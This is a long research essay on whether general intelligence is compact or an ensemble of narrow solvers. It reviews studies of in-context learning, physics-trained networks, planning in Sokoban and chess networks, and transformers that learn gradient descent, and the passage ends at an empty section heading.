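*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* describes two ways a system could be good at many things. Under the *compact* hypothesis, some efficient methods work across real-world problems without being collections of narrower methods. Under the *ensemble* hypothesis, such methods either don't exist or are too slow to be useful, so a general intelligence has to combine many narrow solvers. "Compact" here means undivided rather than short, so the post doesn't count AIXI as compact even though its definition is brief.

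How fast AI could advance depends partly on which hypothesis is right. If a system makes all its predictions with one undivided method, improving that method for the weather should also improve its predictions about prices, whereas an ensemble of separate methods could get better at forecasting the weather without getting better at predicting prices.

The post leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, mainly because of evidence from the brain. It cites brain damage that affects only face recognition, as well as perceptual narrowing. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The post concludes from this that even face recognition isn't fully general. But this looks like a flexible process specialised by experience, as with the monkeys' face areas.

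A commenter made a similar point by separating three kinds of system:

- a *simple* system applies one process to every task without adapting it
- a *universally adaptable* system needs special-purpose processes, but can create them when a new kind of task arrives
- a *specialised ensemble* has special-purpose processes and can do little beyond them

The post's author replied that "ensemble" had mostly meant the adaptable kind. The original definition did allow for a system that generates narrow solvers as needed.

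Both sides can cite adaptable systems as examples, because these systems use one process to produce separate solvers for tasks such as playing chess and recognising faces. Only the problem given to the process changes. AlphaEvolve, for example, works this way when it writes a different search program for each mathematical problem.

It also becomes harder to say which improvements will spread. The commenter noted that knowledge of particular chess positions wouldn't help with Go in any of the three kinds of system. A better way of creating solvers could help more widely, but the author expected it to speed up learning in new fields without making existing solvers more accurate. This benefit is narrower than the compact hypothesis implies, but it could still be large for a system that is often given new problems.

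The author also suggested that the more structure the world has, the more it favours a compact method. The commenter gave the counterexample of a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes, which has plenty of structure to exploit, but where a climber has to learn the location of each spike. Physics may be similar, since a few laws underlie both rivers and planets, but the useful shortcuts for predicting them are different.

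### What decides between stored and general solutions

In-context learning is a small-scale version of the adaptable option, because the model works out how to do a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. Researchers can train small transformers on a chosen number of tasks and test whether the models have stored those tasks or learned a rule that also works on new ones.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies a case simple enough to solve mathematically. It has D topics, each with its own probabilities for K possible tokens. Each training document comes from one topic, and the network has to predict the next token.

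A specialised predictor stores every topic and uses the document so far to work out which one it is reading. The general, in-context predictor stores no topics. If a token has appeared c times among the first t tokens, it predicts that the next token will be the same one with probability

(c + 1)/(t + K)

With 32 possible tokens, one that has appeared 3 times in the first 8 gets a probability of 4/40, or 10%. This calculation works equally well on a topic the network has never seen.

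The setup closely matches the storage model. Storing D topics over K tokens takes about D·K numbers, while the general rule belongs to a family with K² adjustable numbers, however many topics there are. With 512 topics and 32 tokens, that is about 16,000 numbers for the topics and 1,000 for the rule. The description term d is zero, because each document describes its own topic. The general rule therefore needs less storage once there are more topics than tokens. Cagnetta and Christensen put the threshold for favouring the rule higher, because they also account for how much it improves predictions.

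The advantage of having fewer numbers is that the network needs less data to learn them. The average loss from not yet knowing them exactly is about

(numbers to learn)/(2 × training tokens)

After 160,000 training tokens, this comes to about 0.05 per token (in natural log probability) for the specialised predictor and 0.003 for the general one. The general rule therefore appears first if there are enough topics.

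But the general rule doesn't last. It has to estimate each topic from scratch, which still adds roughly 0.1 per token to its loss at the end of a 128-token document, however long it trains. The specialised predictor only has to identify a topic it has already stored. Once the number of training tokens is well above D·K, storing the training topics gives better predictions on them. In Cagnetta and Christensen's experiments with one-layer transformers, predictions for new topics improved at first, then got much worse at about the predicted point.

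The storage model misses this because it assumes both options are equally accurate. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat the outcome as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Training favours the simpler general solution early on, then increasingly favours the more accurate stored solution as evidence accumulates. Their formula, with three numbers fitted for each kind of problem, closely predicted how transformers shifted between the two solutions in next-token prediction, regression and classification.

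In these experiments, wider networks were more likely to memorise the training tasks, as if they were penalised less for complexity. This counts somewhat against the idea that larger models will be pushed towards a shared method to save space. In practice, though, larger models usually also train on more varied data, which favours a shared method.

Researchers disagree about whether enough variety can make the general solution permanent. Cagnetta and Christensen say that it will always be replaced as the data grow, unless something limits the network's size or training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that adding tasks delayed the switch more than proportionally, and suggest that it might never happen if the two solutions make nearly the same predictions. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, propose a critical number of tasks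 above which a network never goes back to storing them. Cagnetta and Christensen's theory fixes the number of topics while the data grow, but real training data keep adding new kinds of problem, so the general solution may last longer than their theory suggests.

In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) found a sharp switch from memorising to generalising as the number of training tasks increased, whichever tasks they used for testing. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), further training worsened performance on new tasks when there were few training tasks and improved it when there were many.

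The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to work out a linear rule from examples. Each rule corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training rules all lay within a chosen angle of one central direction. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on directions like those in training. When it was larger, they did about equally well in every direction, including those opposite the centre.

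The networks needed training rules that were both numerous and varied. Across 480 networks, those trained on few rules failed even on new rules close to the old ones, while those trained on many similar rules succeeded only on new rules in the same region. The angle stayed at about 120 degrees when the researchers changed the number of layers or dimensions, but rose to about 135 with noisy data. Training on every direction within 120 degrees covers three quarters of the possible directions in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, so the networks generalised to rules they had never seen only after training on most of the range.

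The specialised networks also did better than ordinary least squares, the standard general method, when they had only a few examples of a familiar kind of rule. Networks trained on the full range performed much like least squares. A specialised solution can therefore work better when a network is mostly given familiar problems, with few examples to go on.

The main experiments used only linear rules, so their similarity was easy to measure as an angle. Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions in small nonlinear problems, but say it is less clear how to measure similarity between more general tasks. Without such a measure, nobody can say how much variety a data set of rivers, orbits and light rays contains, or whether that variety is enough to produce a shared method.

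## What networks learn when trained on physical motion

Researchers have also trained networks on the motion of springs, pendulums and planets, which is closer to Branwen's claim than training them on linear rules. The experiments differ in how much mechanics the designers built in, and those with the least best test whether training would lead a network to a variational method.

### Networks with the equations built in

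Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained two networks on a frictionless mass on a spring. An ordinary network took the mass's position q and momentum p and predicted how fast each was changing. Its simulated mass slowly spiralled inwards, as if there were friction, because small errors added up. The other network produced a single number H for each q and p, and the program worked out the motion from the slopes of H:

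dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

These are Hamilton's equations, a version of mechanics in which H is usually the total energy. H stays constant along any motion that obeys them, because

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)·(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)·(∂H/∂q) = 0

The second network would therefore conserve some quantity no matter what function it learned. On data from a real pendulum, which loses a little energy to friction, it wrongly kept the energy roughly constant.

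A Lagrangian network learns L instead and gets the acceleration from the Euler–Lagrange equation. It can work with velocities, which helps when the right momentum is hard to write down. *Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2020) reports that such networks can model complex systems on which Hamiltonian ones fail. *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (Hills, Grütter and Hudson, 2015) presents a program that searches for the simplest Lagrangian that fits a set of observed motions. *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026) lets the learned Lagrangian depend on time when necessary, as it is for the damped oscillator.

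Supplying some mechanics still helps. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) compares a model that predicts visual features with a version that also learns mechanics from labelled examples. Over 400 steps, adding mechanics reduced the angle error from 0.88 to 0.22 radians for a pendulum and from 1.13 to 0.04 radians for a damped one. Much of the gain may have come from the labels, because a damped-pendulum version that predicted the next state without an energy equation had nearly the same angle error. The energy equation mainly reduced the energy error, by a factor of 5.9.

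All these systems can use a principle from mechanics once someone has written it into the program, but they provide no evidence that a system would learn the principle through training.

### A choice of 172 terms

*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) gives networks more freedom. For each mechanical system, a separate small network learns a function S(x, y), which assigns one number to every position x and velocity y. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of terms. These terms are built from four vectors (x, y and the slopes of S with respect to each) and six matrices (the second derivatives of S and their inverses). Each term is a vector on its own or multiplied by one or two matrices, which gives 4 + 24 + 144 = 172 terms.

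This allows several correct formulas for the same motion. Writing a subscript for each derivative, take an oscillator whose acceleration is −x:

- If S is the total energy, ½y² + ½x², the single term −S_x gives −x. This is the Hamiltonian form.
- If S is the Lagrangian, ½y² − ½x², the Euler–Lagrange equation gives the acceleration as S_yy⁻¹(S_x − S_xy·y), which is also −x.
- The network can ignore S and use the vector x with a weight of −1.

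Fu and colleagues started with the oscillator and added a new system every 10,000 training steps: a pendulum, a body falling under gravity, an oscillator that obeys special relativity, and two invented variations on it. They repeated this with up to 1,000 random starting points. To classify a network, they fitted its S as a multiple of the kinetic energy plus a multiple of the potential energy. They counted it as Hamiltonian if the two multiples had the same sign and Lagrangian if they had opposite signs.

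Over 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian on the oscillator or pendulum, but they shifted to the Lagrangian form from the gravity problem onwards. They also used fewer terms as systems were added. In one network that Fu and colleagues examined closely, the number of terms that mattered for the oscillator fell from 20 to 6. Some networks that had failed on an early system succeeded after training on harder ones.

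The team also checked how well combinations of a network's terms could reproduce each formula. For the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, the fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.97 for the Lagrangian form and 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. For the relativistic oscillator, both fits were above 0.999.

These results support the idea that variety favours a shared formula, but much of that formula was built into the design. Every network had to learn a function S for each system and pass it through the same final layer, so it could not learn a separate formula for each system. The 172 terms include the exact pieces of the Euler–Lagrange equation. All the listed systems also have Lagrangians, as nearly all systems with one coordinate do.

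The choice of coordinates also favoured the Lagrangian. Hamilton's equations need momentum, but the networks received velocity, and in the relativistic systems and the double pendulum momentum is not a fixed multiple of velocity. Fu and colleagues concede that the shift is therefore "not extremely surprising". But coordinates don't explain the shift on the gravity problem, where momentum equals velocity for a body of unit mass and both forms work. The shift there may reflect a real bias towards the Lagrangian, but the classification is rough, since many learned functions lay near the border between the two forms. The order of the systems also affected which terms remained.

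Adding friction would make this a harder test. The acceleration of a damped oscillator with unit mass and stiffness is −x − cy. A network could fit it exactly with S = ½x² + cxy and the single term −S_x, but this S is neither an energy nor a Lagrangian, so low error with a learned S is not evidence of a variational principle. It would be more impressive if networks trained on both damped and undamped systems still settled on the Lagrangian form.

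Even a network with the Lagrangian form calculates only the acceleration at one instant. Fu and colleagues simulated the double pendulum by stepping its motion forward in time with a Runge–Kutta method.

### Orbits learned from data alone

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with no built-in mechanics to predict planets' next coordinates. The model had 109 million parameters, and the training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. Its forecasts had an R² above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

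A network could make such forecasts without working out the masses, relative positions and velocities that together determine the motion. To test whether the network had worked these out, Vafa and colleagues devised the *inductive bias probe*. They fine-tuned (further trained) copies of the trained network on small new tasks, each with 100 examples. In each task, the correct answer was a simple function of the true masses, positions and velocities. After fine-tuning, a network that uses these quantities should give similar answers for two planets in nearly the same state.

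They repeated this with 100 tasks and compared the results with those of an "oracle", a reference model that sees the true state. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

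| Sample | Formula fitted to the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times. In a simpler setting with only two bodies of similar mass, the transformer's predictions still led to a wrong formula, m₁/exp(r).

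The table establishes that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, but the table is weaker evidence for that than it looks. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model, and if its predictions follow no simple law, a formula search may well return a different odd formula for each sample.

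This network did not learn even a usable law of gravity from ten million solar systems, far more than the few thousand in Branwen's example. However, it was small by current standards, and all its data came from one kind of problem.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on language models. They gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions in five orbits and ten force values for each orbit, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining values were poor. Far stronger models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

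### Tokens and context length

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to recover the coordinates from the trained network's tokens, R² was only 0.86. Coordinates this imprecise would make it hard for the network to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

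More data improved the map and more bins made it worse. In a simpler test with sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality.

Using the coordinates directly as numbers avoided the problem, but small errors built up until simulated planets fell into their star or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the forecasts more stable, and they then beat the best forecasts made using bins.

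The network still did not represent forces precisely until the researchers shortened its context, the number of past positions it could use. The table gives the R² for reading two kinds of quantity from its activations.

| Context | Gravitational force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long context, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve, much as Johannes Kepler did. It has to work locally when given only two positions, which are enough for a stepping rule like the one for the thrown ball.

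Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts gave better forecasts, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training therefore favoured this specialised solution whenever it was available. Limiting the context to two positions effectively builds in the assumption that the law is local, and locality is part of what Newton had to discover.

Neither solution is an action principle. The local solution steps forward from the present. The ellipse describes a whole path, and its size fixes the planet's energy, so it resembles the shortcuts that conservation laws provide. But the network doesn't use a functional to compare the ellipse with other paths, and the method fails when several planets pull strongly on one another. This fits Branwen's concession about a network that models only Pluto.

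*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) describes a similar case. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. A transformer that received the grid as one long row ran the game correctly in 39.1% of trials. It succeeded in every trial when given two-dimensional position labels, with no extra parameters. A network can therefore fail to find a simple law because of how its data is formatted, even when the law is well within its capacity.

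### Information that a network holds but may not use

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge that Vafa and colleagues were trying to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and estimated the force with a linear probe (a weighted sum of the network's activations). On new solar systems, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for the same kind of probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network.

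Fine-tuning had weakened the network's record of speed and distance but not of mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the first force test by Vafa and colleagues, which used only our solar system. It fits their table of five formulas less well, since they say they drew the data for those from thousands of systems with varied stars. The probe's estimates were also still off by about 25% on average, and the formula fitted to them was 1/r² plus a leftover term.

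A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. To test whether a network uses a pendulum's energy, Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, found the direction in its activations that tracks the energy, replaced the value along that direction with one from a different swing, and let the network finish its prediction. If the network used the energy, its output should have shifted to match the new value.

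The probe recovered the energy almost perfectly, but the swap hardly affected the predicted next state, with a correlation of −0.01 between the change in energy and the change in output. Results were similar for planetary orbits and for Poseidon-B, a fluid model with 158 million parameters that other researchers had trained. When Liao and Cao trained a new output on the same pendulum activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, the correlation rose to 0.97.

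The second result is unsurprising, because they had trained that output on a quantity that depends on energy. Comparing two networks trained on waves is more informative. A probe recovered energy with an R² of 0.99 from the network trained to predict energy, but only 0.13 from the one trained to predict the next state. So a network trained only to forecast may not even encode energy. Liao and Cao acknowledge that swapping a single direction can miss information the network also stores elsewhere.

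*Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports contrary evidence. It finds features that track energy inside language models as they forecast physical motion. Its analysis of the models' gradients suggests that the predictions depend heavily on those features, though gradients are less direct evidence than a swap. Nobody has reported a swap for the force in the networks of Liu and colleagues either, but a network given only two positions could hardly predict the third without something equivalent to the force.

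### Large physics models

Branwen's argument is about networks trained on many kinds of system, and several now exist. One of them, Walrus, predicts the next state of many simulated systems, including fluids. *Physics Steering* (2025) compares Walrus's activations in contrasting conditions, finds the direction that separates them, and adds that direction to the activations while the model predicts. This changes the predicted behaviour in understandable ways, even in unrelated systems, so Walrus seems to share some concepts across fields. *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a physics model also transferred from simulations to real turbulence.

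The sharing has limits. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tests five designs on eight kinds of dynamics and calls their ability "highly conditional". Performance depended on the type of equation, how far ahead the model had to predict, and the mix of training data. Sharing a concept also doesn't imply sharing a method. A model could represent swirling motion the same way everywhere and still use different rules to predict what happens next.

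### A test for an action principle

None of these studies tested for the action itself, and forecasting is a poor task for finding it, because a network can forecast with less computation by using a stepping rule. A better experiment would give a network the start and end of a motion and its duration, and train it to fill in the path between them. The data should cover many systems, including some with friction. The network would also need enough layers or loops to improve a draft of the path gradually.

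Researchers would then look for that draft in the activations, change one position, and see how the network adjusts the others. The ball that returns to the hand after 2 seconds has heights of 0, 3.75, 5, 3.75 and 0 metres at half-second intervals. Suppose the researchers hold the middle height at 6 metres. A network that steps forwards in time would change only the later heights, to 5.75 and 3 metres. A network that works on the whole path would keep both ends at 0 and raise the heights just before and after the middle to 4.25 metres.

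Adjusting both sides would not be enough to prove that the network uses an action. It could instead correct the draft until every step obeyed Newton's law, or minimise the squared error in that law. The symmetry behind the Helmholtz conditions can separate these possibilities. If the corrections come from a functional, the positions at steps 5 and 6 affect each other's corrections equally. For a damped oscillator, the different methods would leave different traces:

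| Method inside the network | Positions that change when the middle one does | Effects of steps 5 and 6 on each other | Reach of each correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping forwards | Later ones only | One way | Does not apply |
| Correcting violations of Newton's law | Both sides | Unequal | One step |
| Minimising the squared error | Both sides | Equal | Two steps |
| Following the action | Both sides | Equal | One step |

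A network that reached its answer in one step would leave none of these traces, and larger corrections at some times than at others could obscure the symmetry. The motions should also be short enough for the action to have a minimum. Before trusting a negative result, researchers should check that their measurements work on a program known to use the action. *Nature's Cost Function* (2023) provides such a program, which simulates physics by minimising the action directly.

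To show that the method is shared, researchers would need to make a further swap, copying the network's internal description of a system with gravity of 6 metres per second squared into its calculation for the ball, where gravity is 10. If the same later layers then produced a path that peaked at 3 metres instead of 5, the network would be applying one procedure to a new description. Researchers should also train the network on a system that has no Lagrangian, such as x″ = x² + y² with y″ = 0. If it handled this system as easily as the others, using the same layers, it would be relying on something more general than an action principle.

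## Search and gradient descent inside trained networks

That test for an action principle is still a proposal, but researchers have looked inside trained networks for two other general methods, search and gradient descent. As with the physics networks, the best test of whether networks discover these methods on their own is to study ones whose designers built in neither. To find out whether a network relies on a method, researchers disturb the method and measure how much the network's answers change.

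### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull them, so one wrong push may make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the box-pushing game Sokoban from rewards, without a built-in search procedure or model of the rules. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network runs through the layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from a square's numbers, from which side the player will next step onto it and in which direction a box will next leave it. Across the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the network had to wait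 five steps before moving, the routes came to match its later moves more closely.

To test whether the network used the routes, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route to the solution. The network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction to the first square of the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels the network then solved by the long route, with results for patterns from untrained probes in brackets.

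| Layer changed | Player takes the long way | Box goes the long way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 (33.7) | 56.2 (31.5) |
| 2 | 90.1 (29.8) | 72.7 (30.9) |
| 3 | 98.8 (27.8) | 80.6 (4.1) |

The 200 levels of each kind were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, but the gap is large in nearly every case.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm in a separately trained network of the same design. They found that the plan is visible without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, 59 carry information about paths. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network makes a plan in roughly five steps:

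1. Weights that respond to the colours of boxes and targets switch on path channels in nearby squares.
2. Other weights extend these paths a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls and targets add negative numbers, which stop the paths from running through them.
4. If a path reaches a dead end, the extension weights carry the negative numbers back along it. This erases the last few squares, so another path can grow.
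5. Where several directions compete for one square, each suppresses the others until only the strongest is left.

In one level, a path growing back from the target went up, turned right and hit a wall. Negative numbers then spread back to an earlier fork, pruning that branch, and the path took the other one. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route through it. In a larger test, the same change prevented pruning in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves and 49% for channels that store moves in the next ten or so steps.

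The network depends heavily on its path channels. Erasing what they had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar mechanisms. In the main network, the competition between directions appeared within the first 1% of training. A partial planner was probably already useful by then, because a path only two or three squares long can solve an easy level.

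Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself optimises for a goal. It generates and compares candidate plans, so it meets the definition of internal search, but it doesn't compare their lengths. When the researchers started it with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, each two squares from completion, it chose the longer one. It usually finds short routes because they connect first. The training reward included a penalty for every step, but the numbers in the path channels do not measure that penalty.

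The planner can accept a different goal in a limited sense, in that moving a target changes the plan, because the same weights respond to a target wherever it is. Bush and colleagues changed the route but not the goal, and neither team reports testing a new kind of goal. A simple test would be to switch on the path channels beside an unmarked square, as if it were a target, and see whether the network pushes a box there. A goal such as keeping two boxes apart would be harder to set, because it gives the network no destination from which to extend a path.

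The planner also couldn't easily be used for another subject, because its channels stand for directions on a grid and its extension weights encode how boxes move. It has trouble even with larger Sokoban boards, because the paths fade with distance. The network failed on zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide, but it could solve them up to a width of 25 after the researchers strengthened some of its weights by 20%. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network playing a simplified version of *Pac-Man* and in a different type of network playing Sokoban, so the finding isn't limited to one design and game.

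### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The network can also play alone by giving every legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using puzzles with one clearly winning line.

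The researchers altered each position slightly so that the winning move no longer worked, then copied the network's activity for one square from the altered position into the original. Replacing the activity for the square where the player's *second* move would land had one of the biggest effects, making the correct first move much less likely. They also found an attention head (a unit that moves information between squares) that carries information from that square back to the landing square of the first move. But they followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

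Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question using 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Disturbing a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it compares the two. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though those of the fourth were faint.

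This look-ahead works differently in different positions. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In those puzzles, replacing its activity reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 0.73, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 33%. It mattered much less in other puzzles. It was more active when checkmate was near, and a different head contributed more in longer lines without checkmate. But the same head handled near and distant moves if they followed the same pattern of squares. Cruz could not determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

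Leela is also weaker evidence than the Sokoban network that networks can discover search on their own. It was trained to predict which moves a search program would examine most, so it learned from the results of search even though nobody built search into the network.

The clearest evidence about reliance comes from puzzles that Leela solves internally and then gets wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. The correct move often ranked first in a middle layer, then dropped in later layers. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 similar ones that the network solved.

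The look-ahead was still working in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could identify the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In one forgotten checkmate, cutting a single link between two squares reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

Sandmann and colleagues trace the failures to a preference for safe moves in the late layers. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quieter move. When they adjusted the activity in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

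The adjustment probably does more than recover answers the network had already found, since it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had previously got right. Sacrifices are common in chess puzzles, so making the network bolder would help even where its look-ahead had found nothing. Still, the training objective can't explain the failures, because the search program that supplies Leela's training targets gave the correct move an average of 93% of the weight on the forgotten puzzles. A preference for safety that helps in ordinary games seems to have carried over to positions where it is wrong.

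### A gradient step in one layer

Transformers can learn in context to fit a line to examples. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single simplified attention layer can do this with exactly the calculation that gradient descent would use.

Suppose the prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, and the task is to predict the answer for a new input x. A linear model predicts w·x, and its average squared error (halved for convenience) is

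L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

so the prediction for the new input is

w·x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

In linear attention, every token has a key and a value, and the new token has a query. The layer multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds up the results:

output = Σ valueᵢ × (keyᵢ · query)

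If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are the answers yᵢ and the query is x, this is the same sum. The layer's output weights supply the factor η/N.

Suppose the prompt pairs input 1 with output 2 and input 2 with output 4, and the new input is 3. The sum is 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30. With η = 0.4 and N = 2, the factor η/N is 0.2 and the prediction is 6, which is correct.

Ordinary training can find these weights. *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that trained transformers ended up with the same weights that von Oswald and colleagues had constructed by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, a single linear attention layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent. But such a layer can do little except add up values weighted by matches, so the result depends heavily on the layer's design.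 The layer's only objective is also fixed as squared error, with no input for specifying another.

### Other update rules

Plain gradient descent works poorly when inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the training examples are x = (2, 0) with answer 2 and x = (0, 1) with answer 1. The correct weights are (1, 1), but one step from zero with step size η gives (2η, η/2), and no η makes both numbers 1. Preconditioned gradient descent fixes this by rescaling the step in each direction. Dividing each number by the average squared input in its direction, which is 2 for the first and ½ for the second, gives (1, 1) when η = 1.

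Trained transformers can learn such a correction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the correction depends on the inputs the network typically saw in training, so the learned algorithm contains information about that data. If the inputs in a later prompt have a different spread, a correction stored in the weights may fit them poorly.

Researchers have since matched transformers to many other rules. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) lists Newton-type methods, which also use the curvature of the error, and hand-built transformers that choose among several learning algorithms. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) propose two more versions of gradient descent for sorting examples into classes.

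*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) uses a task in which each token depends on one of the few tokens before it. The probability that a given earlier position is the one that matters varies between sequences, so the network has to estimate these probabilities. Mirror descent updates its estimates by multiplying them instead of adding to them, which keeps them positive, and then rescales them to add up to 1.

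The construction needs three layers. The first calculates how likely each earlier position is to have produced each token, the second averages these scores over the sequence, and the third turns the averages into probabilities. If two positions have average scores of 0.6 and 0.4 and the third layer multiplies scores by 5, the first position gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e²) ≈ 0.73 and the second gets 0.27. Three-layer transformers trained from scratch closely matched the construction, including its attention patterns. Deeper transformers performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent, although similar performance alone doesn't prove that they used it.

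These rules all reduce some error, but they are different procedures, and most of the experiments trained a new transformer on one family of problems. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that training can produce an optimiser suited to its data than that one network would use the same optimiser for every kind of problem.

### MesaNet

Designers can also build the optimiser into the network themselves. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model whose layers solve a regression problem at every token. Each layer treats the keys so far as inputs and the values as answers, finds the linear rule with the smallest squared error (plus a small penalty on large weights), and applies it to the current query. For the prompt in which 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and ignoring the penalty, the layer would divide 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 by 1² + 2² = 5 to get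 the rule "multiply by 2", without needing the right step size. Training determines the keys and values, and therefore which regression problems the layers solve.

The largest version had a billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Its perplexity on held-out text was 10.83, slightly better than the 10.89 of Gated DeltaNet, a similar model that takes one corrective step per token instead of solving the whole problem. On reasoning tests that need a long context, it scored 45.0%, compared with 44.8% for Gated DeltaNet and 45.5% for a standard transformer.

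The transformer was much better at finding facts given earlier in the text, scoring 52.3% to MesaNet's 41.8%. It keeps every earlier token available, while MesaNet compresses them into a summary of fixed size. MesaNet was better at unscrambling words, scoring 10.1% to the transformer's 7.0%. These models are small, but the results are no evidence that an exact optimiser in every layer makes other methods unnecessary. The optimiser also takes extra computation, though letting the solver stop early cut the average from 30 steps to about 9 with no loss of accuracy.

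### Different circuits for the same task

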